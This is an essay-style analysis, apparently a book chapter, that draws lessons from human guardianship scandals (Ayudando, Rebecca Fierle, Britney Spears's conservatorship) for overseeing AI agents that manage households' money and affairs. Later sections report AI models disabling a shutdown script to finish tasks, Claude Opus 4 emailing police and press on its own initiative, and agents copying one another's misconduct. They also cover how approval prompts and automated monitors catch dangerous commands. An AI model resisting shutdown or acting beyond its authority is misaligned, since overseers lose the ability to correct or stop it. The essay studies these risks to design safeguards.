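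Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to protect customers' data and security details, and an employee can break confidentiality rules while doing useful safety work. Nobody has accused OpenAI of anything like Ayudando's thefts, and these researchers, unlike the accountant, spoke publicly within days. But when other staff next see something worrying, their response will depend on what they believe happened. At present the employer writes the confidentiality policy, investigates breaches and chooses the penalty. It would help if someone outside the company could see the evidence and rule on whether a disclosure was proper.

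California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A researcher who reported that a steward was overcharging each household by $20 a month might not be protected under that provision, even if the total was enormous. Contracts can also keep people quiet after they leave. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements under which they could have lost their vested shares for criticising the company.

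Other AI systems might act as the clerk, because a steward will probably pass work to other agents, which will see parts of what it does. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic described tests in which the model came across apparent fraud by its users. When it had access to email and had been told to act boldly, it sometimes wrote to law enforcement and the press. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues studied this behaviour more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) and found that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Models reported less when their assigned task was complicated, and more when their instructions encouraged them to act morally.

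Those results suggest that an AI clerk would be an unreliable whistleblower in practice, because an agent in a busy steward's system will have a complicated task and no reminder about morality. An agent can also misread an innocent payment, and a model that emails the police whenever it suspects wrongdoing could do a lot of damage across millions of accounts. It would be safer to give agents one place to send concerns, run by someone with access to the bank's records and no ties to the developer. Even then, an agent running on the same model as the steward may see nothing to report, and AI agents readily imitate one another's misconduct.

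It is also possible that nobody would report. A user could run a freely available model on a home computer, with no company behind it. The bank would then be the only other party to see the payments, and banks look more for fraud by strangers than for bad service by an agent the customer has authorised.

### Who could be bonded?

The AI system corresponds to the guardian, but it would be a poor risk for a surety. It owns nothing, so the surety could not recover what it paid out, and the threat of recovery would not restrain the AI. New Mexico accepts collateral in place of a surety, and a person or company could in principle deposit money in the AI's name, but the depositor would bear any loss.

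The deployer, the company that sells the steward to households, is a better candidate to buy the bond. It has a contract with each user, knows how much money the steward can move, and could bond each account under a formula like New Mexico's. If the user kept most of their savings out of the steward's reach, the bond would be small. But a deployer that rents its model from another company may be unable to fix a fault in it, and a small firm could go bankrupt soon after its surety had paid.

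Making the developer liable gives it a reason to be careful, and it is the party that can retrain the model. It also has more assets than the deployer. But one developer may supply thousands of deployers, and a single fault could produce claims against all of them at once. A sensible rule might require the deployer to be bonded for ordinary losses and let its surety recover from the developer when the model was at fault. The surety would then have a reason to find out which company caused the loss, which an injured user would struggle to do.

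The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial loss, so it probably would not cover a family's savings lost by an AI steward on bad investments. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate AI liability proposal that would have made it easier for victims to prove their case.

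### Losses too large to insure

An insurer can cover thousands of human guardians because they mostly go wrong separately. If 1,000 guardians each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $50,000 loss, the insurer should expect about ten losses a year, or $500,000 in claims, and will rarely pay more than $1 million. If 1,000 AI stewards instead run on the same model, which has a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere at once, the average yearly cost is still $500,000, but the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 million in the other. With a million users, the bad year would cost $50 billion. Ayudando was a small example of the same problem, since a single dishonest office had 969 victims.

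The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one AI supplier's mistake. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

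Berkley's proposed exclusion covered claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. If a court read those words as the 10th Circuit read Desert State's policy, they could also bar a claim that human managers had failed to supervise a steward. A company might then have no cover for the negligence its customers were suing over. If a developer described its model as safe in its insurance application when its own tests had found the model hiding transactions, the insurer could also try to rescind the policy, as Travelers did. A law that made cover compulsory could stop insurers from using that defence against victims and let the insurers pursue the developer instead.

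AI companies can buy only modest insurance cover compared with their possible losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources thought the figure was much lower, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for large legal claims. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling specialist policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This avoids a long argument about fault, but a steward could meet every benchmark in the policy and still serve its user badly in ways they do not measure.

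Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang are more hopeful. In *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), they argue that insurers will demand sound standards and audits because they pay when things go wrong, much as fire insurers once pushed for safer buildings. They founded a company that sells AI insurance, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible for common losses, which produce plenty of claims to learn from. The incentive weakens above the policy limit, because an insurer that can lose at most $50 million has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $100 million or $100 billion.

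The same is true of the developer. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can pay only what it has, so its expected liability is $100 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $200 million to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests making up the difference with punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster. That could work if near misses happen, someone reports them, and a court can tell how close they came. A developer facing such damages would also have a strong reason to hide near misses.

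Nuclear power offers another model. American reactor operators must each buy $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident cost more than that, every operator would have to contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety. Cristian Trout has proposed compulsory government insurance for AI developers, with fees based on expert estimates of the risk each one poses. Those estimates would be hard to make because there are no records of past AI catastrophes to base them on. Harm from a steward could also be harder to notice than a reactor accident. Households whose steward had cost them 1% of their savings every year might never file a claim, so the fund would look solvent despite their losses.

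## Rebecca Fierle in Florida: medical decisions and prior court approval

Ayudando's victims eventually got back part of their money, but Steven Stryker's death could not be reversed. Stryker, who was 75, choked on food and died in a Tampa hospital on 13 May 2019. The staff did not try to revive him because Rebecca Fierle, his court-appointed guardian, had signed a do-not-resuscitate order for him. Stryker had told his daughter and a psychiatrist that he wanted to live.

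### How Stryker came to have a guardian

Stryker was a Navy veteran with bipolar disorder and a chronic condition that made it hard to swallow. In August 2018 he was a patient at Florida Hospital Orlando, now AdventHealth Orlando, which asked a court to appoint an emergency guardian and recommended Fierle. The hospital said in its petition that his daughter's whereabouts were unknown. According to Spectrum News (2019), investigators later found her contact details in a document on file at the hospital and through "a quick Google search". A friend, Linda Lanier, said he had already chosen her to make decisions for him if he no longer could. Judge Janet Thorpe appointed Fierle about a month after the petition.

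The Okaloosa County clerk of court's office investigated for the state, and the Orlando Sentinel's *Man died after Orlando legal guardian filed ‘do not resuscitate’ order* (2019) quotes the office's report at length. A psychiatrist who examined Stryker in Tampa thought he could not make every decision for himself but could decide that he wanted to live. The psychiatrist called Fierle's reasons "not rational", because the condition is not usually terminal, and asked the hospital to cancel the order and hold an ethics consultation. The people at that meeting concluded that Fierle, as guardian, had the authority to decide, which is easier to settle than whether her decision was right. The order stayed in place.

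Stryker's daughter complained to the court on 9 May. Stryker died four days later, a few weeks before a procedure that would have helped him eat.

Fierle told the investigators that Stryker had agreed to the order and that the issue was "quality of life rather than quantity". They did not believe her, because his daughter, his friend and the psychiatrist all contradicted her. The investigators found that she had kept the order in place against his wishes and had broken the state's standards for guardians.

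### Other patients and the hospital's payments

Fierle also said she signed such orders regularly. The investigators could not tell how many she had signed, because she had not asked the court's permission and guardianship files do not normally include the orders. Thorpe found that Fierle had "abused her powers", removed her from nearly 100 cases and revoked the orders she had signed for those wards. Fierle then resigned from all her cases, about 450 in 13 counties. Some of her orders covered wards who had no significant health problems, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Staff Final Bill Analysis* (2023).

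The county comptroller, who audits local government, found that AdventHealth had paid Fierle nearly $4 million over about ten years for services to 682 patients. Only 210 of them were in guardianship cases, according to News 6's *Embattled Orlando guardian didn't report $4 million billed to AdventHealth, report finds*, and it was unclear what authority she had over the other 472. The comptroller inferred that she had probably obtained resuscitation orders for those patients too, because her invoices often mentioned them, but nobody had counted the orders. Thorpe's ruling could not protect these patients because no court was supervising their care.

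AdventHealth paid Fierle $130 an hour, twice the maximum the court allowed. She billed the hospital $2,222.64 for one set of services in May 2016, and the court also let her take $1,192.24 from the ward for the same services. The comptroller found that her undisclosed business relationships created conflicts of interest, but this does not show that money influenced her medical decisions. AdventHealth says that Fierle double-billed it and that it will no longer pay guardians.

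Police arrested Fierle in February 2020, and prosecutors charged her with aggravated abuse and neglect of an elderly person. The judge declared a mistrial because the jury could not agree, as News 6's *Mistrial declared in trial of Florida guardian accused of client's abuse, neglect* (2022) reports. Before a second trial, she pleaded no contest to neglect, accepting punishment without admitting guilt. She received four years' probation, according to ABC Action News. The judge called what she did "wrong", but no jury found that she had caused Stryker's death.

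### Why the accounts could not show it

A guardian's accounting lists money, so it doesn't show an order not to resuscitate, which costs nothing. Fierle's accounts for Stryker would have looked the same whether he wanted the order or opposed it. An auditor with every bank statement, as in Minnesota, would not have learned which was true. His death may even have made the accounts look better, since it ended his expenses.

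Florida guardians also file a yearly plan that covers the ward's medical care. The plan is due within 90 days after the anniversary month of the guardian's appointment, so Fierle's first yearly plan for Stryker would have been due around the end of 2019, about seven months after he died. The clerks might not have reviewed it carefully either. The Orange County Comptroller's *Audit of the Orange County Clerk of Court’s Administration* (2021) sampled 51 plans, mostly from 2015 and 2016, and found that the clerks had not told the court about 12 that did not meet the law's requirements. The clerks' standard report on a filing confirmed only that the papers had arrived.

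In 2020 Florida required guardians to give more detail about these orders in their plans. This addressed the missing records, but they were not the only problem. A court that reads about an order after the ward's death cannot undo the harm or make the guardian repay it, so for losses of this kind someone has to be able to step in beforehand.

### Asking the court first

Under a *prior approval* rule, a guardian needs the court's permission before doing certain things. The Florida House of Representatives' *Staff Final Bill Analysis* (2020) describes the rules in force when Stryker died.

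| What the guardian wanted to do | What Florida law required in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Pay the ward's taxes and living costs, or invest savings prudently | No permission |
| Sell the ward's home or belongings, borrow money, or make gifts to relatives for tax planning | The court's permission |
| Commit the ward to an institution, start a divorce, or consent to sterilisation or experimental treatment | Permission after the judge had met the ward, appointed an independent lawyer and obtained outside evaluations |
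| Sign an order not to resuscitate | The guardian's signature and a physician's |

Fierle would have needed a judge's permission to sell Stryker's armchair. Many states also require guardians to ask permission before moving a ward out of state.

The strictest form of prior court approval for money is the restricted account, which some courts call a blocked account. The bank acknowledges the court's order in writing and then releases funds only when it receives another order, so keeping the money safe hardly depends on the guardian's honesty.

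A rule that only tells the guardian to ask for approval is much weaker. Fierle was supposed to get the court's approval for her fees, but AdventHealth paid her millions of dollars without the court's knowledge. In nine of 31 other cases that the comptroller sampled, guardians or lawyers had taken fees from wards' money without approval, for a total of more than $59,000. Approval didn't guarantee compliance, either. The comptroller found that some of the assets Fierle was responsible for had sold for less than the value the court had approved.

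### What Florida changed, and what it cost

From July 2020, every guardian in Florida needed a judge's approval before signing a do-not-resuscitate order. In an emergency, the judge had to hold a hearing within 72 hours, and then either rule at once or take evidence within another four days. The legislature did not require the full procedure used for sterilisation or divorce, so the judge did not have to meet the ward or appoint a lawyer, which made decisions quicker and less well informed.

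Problems soon appeared. A coalition of public guardians told a task force that some physicians had refused to give wards comfort care, and that resuscitation had injured some wards and caused needless suffering. Petitions took time to prepare, physicians declined to sign forms or come to court, and some courts missed the deadlines. Guardians have an interest in filing fewer petitions, but these are the problems one would expect from requiring prior court approval, since a hearing can come too late to help a dying ward much.

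In 2023 the legislature relaxed the rule, which now appears in the Florida Statutes' *Guardianship power regarding life-prolonging procedures* (2024). A professional guardian may now sign a do-not-resuscitate order without prior court approval if the ward is in hospital and two physicians have recorded that death is imminent, that there is no reasonable prospect of recovery and that resuscitation would cause harm or more pain. The guardian must also have told any known next of kin, nobody may have objected, and the court must be told within two business days. Another exception lets a guardian with the court's authority follow instructions the ward wrote in advance.

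In other cases the guardian has to show by clear and convincing evidence that the ward would have chosen the order or, if nobody can tell, that it is in the ward's best interest. A judge often won't be able to assess the medical claims. If nobody objects or asks for a hearing, the judge may decide on the papers alone, including the petition the guardian wrote. Clark County's judges were in much the same position with April Parks.

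The rule would still have given Stryker a good chance, because the guardian must notify the ward as well as the relatives. He would have objected, and an objection requires a hearing, where his psychiatrist could have spoken. The judge would not have needed to understand swallowing disorders to see that Stryker wanted to live. While the court considered the request, hospital staff would have tried to revive him if he choked. Notice to relatives is less dependable, since the guardian must notify them only "if known", and the hospital had already told the court that it could not find his daughter.

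### The office that oversees guardians

Requiring prior approval does not stop a guardian who never asks for it, so someone still has to notice when a guardian acts without it. In Florida, this is partly the responsibility of the Office of Public and Professional Guardians, which registers professional guardians and handles complaints about them. The state's Auditor General reported on the office in January 2025, and *Six-Month Follow-up to Auditor General Report No. 2025-092* (Faraj, 2025) reproduces the findings with the office's replies.

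The auditors found that the office had no effective way to check whether private professional guardians were following the standards meant to keep wards safe and properly treated. It had not monitored every public guardian's office once every two years. It was slow to process complaints and start investigations, and it had left some substantiated complaints out of guardians' public profiles. State law required the office to adopt rules for investigating complaints, but it had not done so. The auditors had already reported three of their 11 findings, including the lack of an effective way to monitor private guardians, in August 2020, just over a year after Stryker died.

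The Miami Herald reports that Florida had 566 registered professional guardians during the audit period, and that the state's oversight was compared to letting students grade themselves. Fox 4's *Appalling findings* reports that the state guardianship office received 174 complaints in two years and rarely acted on them.

The office largely agreed with the auditors and blamed the problems on unfilled jobs. It argued more reasonably that publishing an allegation on a guardian's public profile before the guardian has had a chance to answer could be unfair. Seven of the 11 findings were still open in July 2025. The office planned to keep gathering information by survey, with some interviews, and to concentrate on guardians who had already drawn complaints or critical audits. This approach might miss a guardian like Fierle for years, because wards who have died cannot complain.

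When one case goes wrong, the state also has trouble finding the guardian's other wards. *Florida Professional Guardianship Information* (2025), by the legislature's research office, OPPAGA, found that a new statewide database had incomplete data and no unique identifier to link guardians to their cases. In 2026 a Florida House committee voted 24 to 0 for a bill that would let the guardianship office issue subpoenas, see confidential court records and fine guardians.

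### Harms that a steward's reports would miss

The developer of an AI steward would probably measure what is easy to record, such as bills paid on time, returns on savings and users' reported satisfaction. A useful check on these measures is to ask, for each of the steward's powers, which record would look different if the steward misused it. No record that reached the court would have looked different if Fierle misused her power over resuscitation.

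A steward that manages medical appointments might let a cancer screening lapse because the user dislikes going. The user saves the fee, the calendar has fewer clashes, and the satisfaction score goes up. If a tumour appears three years later, the steward's reports won't link it to the missed screening. A steward that sorts messages could gradually stop passing on those from a tiresome but loyal friend, and the user might just feel calmer. A steward could also get a cheaper insurance policy by handing over the user's medical history. Its accounts would show a saving, although nobody could take the information back.

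An outsider such as a health service could measure some of this by comparing screening rates among people whose appointments a steward manages with rates among similar people who make their own. With a million users, even a small difference would show up. The comparison is worth making, but it would reveal a harmful pattern in the steward's decisions too late to help the people already harmed. For the worst irreversible acts, the obvious safeguard is to make the steward ask for approval first.

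### How well people review an agent's requests

Coding agents already ask users to approve actions in advance. Until recently, Anthropic's Claude Code did this by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

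Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm pay 1,053 testers to work on a coding task. The testers knew the firm was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated monitor, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. The published overlaps are enough to fill in the whole table.

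| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the monitor and a person to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the monitor alone.

The testers also got worse as they went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all requests, good and bad. The comparison is rough because these are different groups, but it suggests that a tired reviewer may be hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one.

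These results call for caution because Anthropic sells the monitor and the testers were not protecting their own files. The monitor had also done somewhat worse in its earlier test on real cases, so 89% may overstate its performance. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. But users chose which of the two to use, and may have chosen differently for riskier work.

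Many users had stopped reviewing anyway. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. In August, Anthropic began making the monitor the default. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

People paid more attention when the agent showed them a whole plan, and they rejected 39% of plans. Some of those rejections were surely about taste, and nobody tested whether people spot dangerous plans, but people were evidently reading the plans. An AI steward's user may do better with a few questions about outcomes than with hundreds about steps. Most people can judge a proposal to sell the house and move to Tucson much better than the order in which to close six accounts.

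This kind of approval depends on understanding what the user wants, and it could still work even if the steward's reasoning were far beyond what the user could follow. The user couldn't use it to judge whether the house was sold at a good price, or whether the steward had spent two years making the sale look unavoidable.

### When a delay is worth having

When the reviewer understands neither the plan nor the outcome, requiring approval only delays the action. The delay is useless if the reviewer approves with a click a few seconds later, but a delay of several days can be valuable if it gives someone else time to object, as a hearing would have given Stryker's psychiatrist.

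The wait is worth its cost *c* if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that a steward's request is harmful, *q* is the probability that someone would stop a harmful request during the wait, and *L* is the loss if no one does. If *p* is 0.1% and *q* is 20%, which are invented values, the wait is worth $60 on average for the sale of a $300,000 house and four cents for a $200 bill. Delaying the house sale by a few days may well cost less than $60.

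If an act is easy to reverse, *L* is only what it takes to undo it, so waiting makes most sense before acts that are hard to reverse, such as selling a home, deleting the only copy of family records or giving up a legal right. It makes little sense when the delay would cause harm, as with urgent surgery.

*q* depends on who hears about the request. If the steward both handles the user's messages and sends the warnings, *q* could be close to zero. A bank could hold a large transfer for three days and phone both the user and a relative the user had named, using numbers the steward could not change. This would be a blocked account with a time limit, and the bank would not need to understand the steward's plan.

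A capable steward could work around a simple version of this. It could split a transfer into amounts below the threshold, so the bank would have to add up payments over time. It could also claim an emergency. Florida's exception for dying patients depends on two physicians, so the guardian cannot invoke it alone. An emergency exception for a steward should likewise depend on someone the steward does not control, such as the hospital that needs to be paid.

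## Britney Spears: ending a guardianship

Prior approval can stop one bad decision, but some wards want the whole guardianship to end. The singer Britney Spears had told a Los Angeles court by 2014 that she wanted hers to end, and the court released her in November 2021. Unlike most wards, she was young, rich and famous, and she kept working for most of those years. Her case is still useful because The New York Times obtained confidential court records of what she had said in private. The Las Vegas Sun reprinted the Times report.

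### From an emergency to an indefinite order

James Spears petitioned for a temporary conservatorship over his 26-year-old daughter, Britney, in February 2008, after two involuntary psychiatric holds. A lawyer she consulted at the time has said that she did not want her father in charge. Judge Reva Goetz decided that she was incapable of hiring a lawyer and appointed Samuel Ingham to represent her. Goetz gave her father control of her daily life and, with a co-conservator, her money.

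The order was due to expire at the end of 2008, according to *Britney Spears’ Conservatorship*, a timeline from Biography. That October the court extended it with no end date. Goetz's reasons, quoted in Brooklyn Law School's *“Toxic” Family Feud*, included the complexity of Spears's finances and business. That is a weak reason to leave out an end date, because a working pop star's business gets more complex with every tour, even after a mental health crisis has passed. Within a year of the first order, Spears had released a number one album and was preparing for almost 100 shows.

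By 2021 her father was receiving about $16,000 a month, plus $2,000 for office rent. The court had also granted him 1.5% of the gross revenue from her Las Vegas residency, which reportedly earned $138 million, so his share would have been about $2.1 million. A conservator paid this way has a reason to keep the ward working and the conservatorship running, even if he sincerely believes both are good for her.

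Two Associated Press reports cover the final months of the conservatorship: *Britney Spears can hire own lawyer in conservatorship case* (Dalton, 2021) and *Britney freed* (WHYY, 2021).

| Date | What Spears or her lawyer told the court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | She wanted the conservatorship to end and wanted to explore removing her father | The judge would consider ending it after a year of clean drug tests and a healthy relationship with a therapist, but promised nothing |
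| 2016 | She told a court investigator that she wanted it to end as soon as possible | The investigator recommended keeping it, with "a pathway to independence" |
| 2019 | She had been forced into a mental health facility and made to perform with a fever | Months later her father gave up control of her personal life, citing his health, but kept control of her money |
| November 2020 | She was afraid of her father, and the court should suspend him | The judge declined, and approved a firm to manage the money alongside him |
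| June 2021 | She wanted the conservatorship to end without another evaluation | Ingham resigned, and in July the judge let her choose her own lawyer |
| September 2021 | Her new lawyer, Mathew Rosengart, asked the court to suspend her father | The judge suspended him |
| November 2021 | Nobody opposed ending it | The judge ended it after a 30-minute hearing |

At the public hearing in June, Spears called the conservatorship abusive. According to the transcript in LBC's *Britney Spears' conservatorship statement in full* (2021), she said a therapist had put her on lithium against her wishes, and her conservators would not let her see a doctor to have a contraceptive device removed. Jodi Montgomery, the professional who had taken over Spears's personal affairs in 2019, denied that anyone had forced Spears to use birth control or prevented her from marrying. Vivian Lee Thoreen, the lawyer for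 Spears's father, said he had only ever acted in his daughter's best interests and had had no say in her personal life for nearly two years.

The court did not rule on these allegations. Judge Brenda Penny, who had replaced Goetz, suspended James Spears because of a "toxic environment" (Fortune, 2021). By then he had asked the court to end the conservatorship. In 2024 father and daughter settled their dispute over his legal fees and his management of her finances, according to TheWrap's *Britney Spears and Father Settle Legal Fees*. The terms are secret, so the settlement doesn't show who was right.

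### What kept it going

The conservators controlled most of what Spears would have needed to challenge them. She told the investigator that she had an allowance of $2,000 a week and that her security team or assistant held her credit card. She also had to pay the lawyers on both sides. One firm working for her father billed her $890,000 for about four months of work, including planning how to defend the conservatorship in the media.

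Thoreen had said earlier in 2021 that Spears could ask her own lawyer "any time" to file a petition to end the conservatorship, and had never done so. Spears told the court that she hadn't known she could. Ingham had said that spring that she had not officially asked him to file a petition, according to Court TV's *Britney Spears asks judge to free her from conservatorship*. All three statements may be true, since a client can say for years that she wants to leave without knowing that the law requires a petition. But the court waited for one even though it had known since 2014 that she wanted to leave.

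The people in charge could also treat her complaints as part of the problem. In 2014 she wanted her father to take random alcohol tests. His lawyer called the request inappropriate, and the judge agreed, asking, "And who is she to be demanding that of anybody?" The judge and lawyers on both sides wondered whether her boyfriend was provoking her discontent. Two years later the investigator gave her "susceptibility to undue influence" as one reason to continue the guardianship. Once a court believes a ward is easily influenced, she will struggle to show that any complaint is her own.

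Her success didn't help her either. James Spears and others involved in the conservatorship said it ran smoothly and had rescued her. That may have been partly true, and according to Court TV, Spears herself had credited it with saving her from financial ruin. But in 2021 she said she had lied when she told the world she was happy.

A ward's success under guardianship is weak evidence about whether she needs it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of people who need a conservator do well under one, and that 90% of people who don't need one also do well. A judge who began with even odds that a ward needed a conservator, and then saw her doing well, should lower that estimate only from 50% to 47%. The court would have learned far more by giving Spears control of some of her money for six months than by seeing her complete another successful tour.

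The case changed in 2021, when Spears spoke in public, got a lawyer of her choice and stopped facing opposition from her father. The lawyer, Rosengart, needed four months to end the guardianship. The judge said that California law did not require another evaluation, the condition Spears had most dreaded, if nobody asked for one.

### How often wards get their rights back

Few wards get the public attention that Spears did. Wood and Pogach (2018), in *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights*, report that courts seldom restore a ward's rights and that the data are too poor to say how seldom. An American Bar Association study found only four states that could supply cases, with a total of 275 over three years, or about 23 per state per year. Many wards have dementia and will not recover, so the right restoration rate is certainly below 100%, but nobody knows what it is.

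The National Council on Disability's *Beyond Guardianship* describes the same study in more detail. The guardian filed the petition in 40% of the cases and the ward in almost as many. Hardly anyone opposed the petitions, and about 42% of the wards had no lawyer. A typical successful case involved a person of about 40 with a mental illness and less than $50,000, whose guardian was a relative. Such a case was much more like the last half-hour of the Spears case than the 13 years before it.

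Nearly all of these were successes, because most of the states did not supply failed petitions. North Carolina did, and about three-quarters of its 223 cases succeeded. Elsewhere in the study, petitions succeeded 33% of the time when the guardian opposed them and 50% when the guardian supported them. A guardian's opposition probably lowers the chance of success, but guardians may also be more likely to oppose weak petitions. The study can't include wards who never filed because they didn't know they could or because their guardian refused to help when asked.

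After an appeals court held that a guardian could fight a ward's petition and charge the ward for it, Colorado's legislature barred guardians from opposing or interfering with such petitions. The ban may go too far in some cases, since a guardian may honestly believe that someone is waiting to exploit the ward. A milder rule would let guardians give evidence but make them pay for their own lawyers.

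### Reviews, expiry dates and support

National standards tell probate courts to consider periodically whether each guardianship is still necessary. California had such reviews throughout the Spears case, and one of them produced the 2016 report. The investigator carefully recorded Spears's objections, but the conservatorship lasted another five years. A review does little if the guardianship continues by default and nobody has to carry out the review's advice. The "pathway to independence" had no dates or steps that the court could enforce.

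In Germany, a court that appoints a *Betreuer*, roughly a guardian, must decide within seven years whether to end or extend the arrangement. Since 2023, it must make the first decision within two years if the person objected to the appointment. Extensions can still become routine, but the court must reconsider the arrangement even if the ward doesn't know how to request a review.

Who bears the burden of proof matters as much as the date. In 2018, eight American states required whoever wanted to end a guardianship to prove the case by clear and convincing evidence. Two others followed a model law that puts this burden on whoever wants to keep the guardianship. Once the ward offers enough evidence to raise the question, that person must prove that the guardianship is still needed.

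California made similar changes with laws signed in 2021 and 2022. A court must now end a conservatorship unless clear and convincing evidence shows that the person still qualifies for one and that nothing less restrictive would be enough. Wards can choose their own lawyers, who must argue for what the client wants. If the conservator and ward agree that the conservatorship should end, the judge can often skip the full hearing.

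In 2018, only 12 states guaranteed a lawyer to wards seeking release from guardianship, although a lawyer may matter as much at that stage as Nevada's lawyers do at the start. In *Right to Counsel in Restoration of Rights Cases*, Pollock and Rusciano quote Nina Kohn and Catheryn Koss's view that the right to challenge a guardianship is "virtually meaningless" without a lawyer. Some states have tried telling wards about their rights instead. New Mexico's Supreme Court issued a plain-language bill of rights in 2025, according to the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Reviewing State Laws that Protect the Rights of Adults with a Guardian*. If a guardian lets her ward read it, that document would help a ward who doesn't know she can petition for release.

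*Supported decision-making* can let people leave guardianship even if they still need help. They choose relatives, friends or professionals who explain the options, and then decide for themselves. A court in Indiana ended 27-year-old Jamie Beck's guardianship on this basis, and one in Washington, DC, did the same for an older adult in June 2018. Minnesota law, as quoted by the state's Office of the Legislative Auditor, counts a person as incapacitated only if they cannot manage "even with appropriate technological and supported decision-making assistance".

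There is little evidence on how well supported decision-making works. In *Supported Decision-Making: A Viable Alternative to Guardianship?* (2013), Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell found almost no research on whether people made better or freer decisions with it, and warned that supporters could manipulate the people they were helping. Elizabeth Pell and Virginia Mulkern's 2016 evaluation of a Massachusetts pilot was favourable, but it followed only nine people and had no comparison group. The case for supported decision-making rests mostly on the value of deciding for oneself, whether or not the decisions are better.

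Minnesota's wording seems to cover an AI assistant that explains a lease or reminds someone to pay the rent, so AI could help some people do without a guardian. But a user who accepts every suggestion has in effect handed over the decision. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to undermine users' judgement, for example by scripting personal messages that users sent word for word. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, so ratings would be a poor way to find them.

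### Stopping an AI steward

Ending an AI stewardship looks legally easy, since a user could cancel the contract without proving anything to a judge. An expiry date would help here too. If the steward's authority over savings lapsed every two years unless the user renewed it, someone who had gradually become dependent on the steward would at least have to consider whether to continue. The steward should not write the review that the user relies on for that decision.

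The steward also has to stop when told to. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, explains why this might be hard. An agent with almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. One proposed fix is to adjust the agent's goal so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. Such an agent would not try to stop anyone from pressing it, but it would also have no reason to keep the button working or to build one into the agents it creates.

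Experiments have found that AI models can resist being shut down. For *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (September 2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that a script was about to shut down their computer. Some models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes disabled the script to finish their work, even when told not to interfere. In one set-up this happened 97% of the time.

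In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation of Palisade's early results. They argued that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. That is good evidence against a general drive to survive, but it offers little reassurance to a user whose instructions are unclear, as most people's are. These are also 2025 models on a toy task, and they did not try to hide what they did. If a bank can cancel the steward's access, the user can stop the steward without relying on its cooperation.

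Even a steward that stops at once can be expensive to leave. It may hold the passwords and the reasoning behind each investment, and it may have made agreements with other companies' agents. The higher the cost of leaving, the worse a steward can serve someone before they go. If leaving costs a household $5,000 in fees and lost time, and the household looks five years ahead, a steward can be up to $1,000 a year worse than its best rival without losing the customer. A rule requiring stewards to hand over records in a form any rival could use would lower both amounts.

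Some users will not want to leave their AI steward. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained about losing the older model that the company restored it for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A regulator that tried to withdraw a popular steward might face similar protests from the people it was protecting.

### Who would take over?

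The right to end a stewardship is of little use if nobody else can do the steward's work. Spears had managers and accountants ready, and the court temporarily kept one accountant in place to transfer her affairs back to her. Montgomery had also drawn up a care plan with Spears's doctors. A household that had relied on an AI steward to pay its bills for 20 years would need similar arrangements.

Skills can fade much sooner than that. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% after only a few months of using it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

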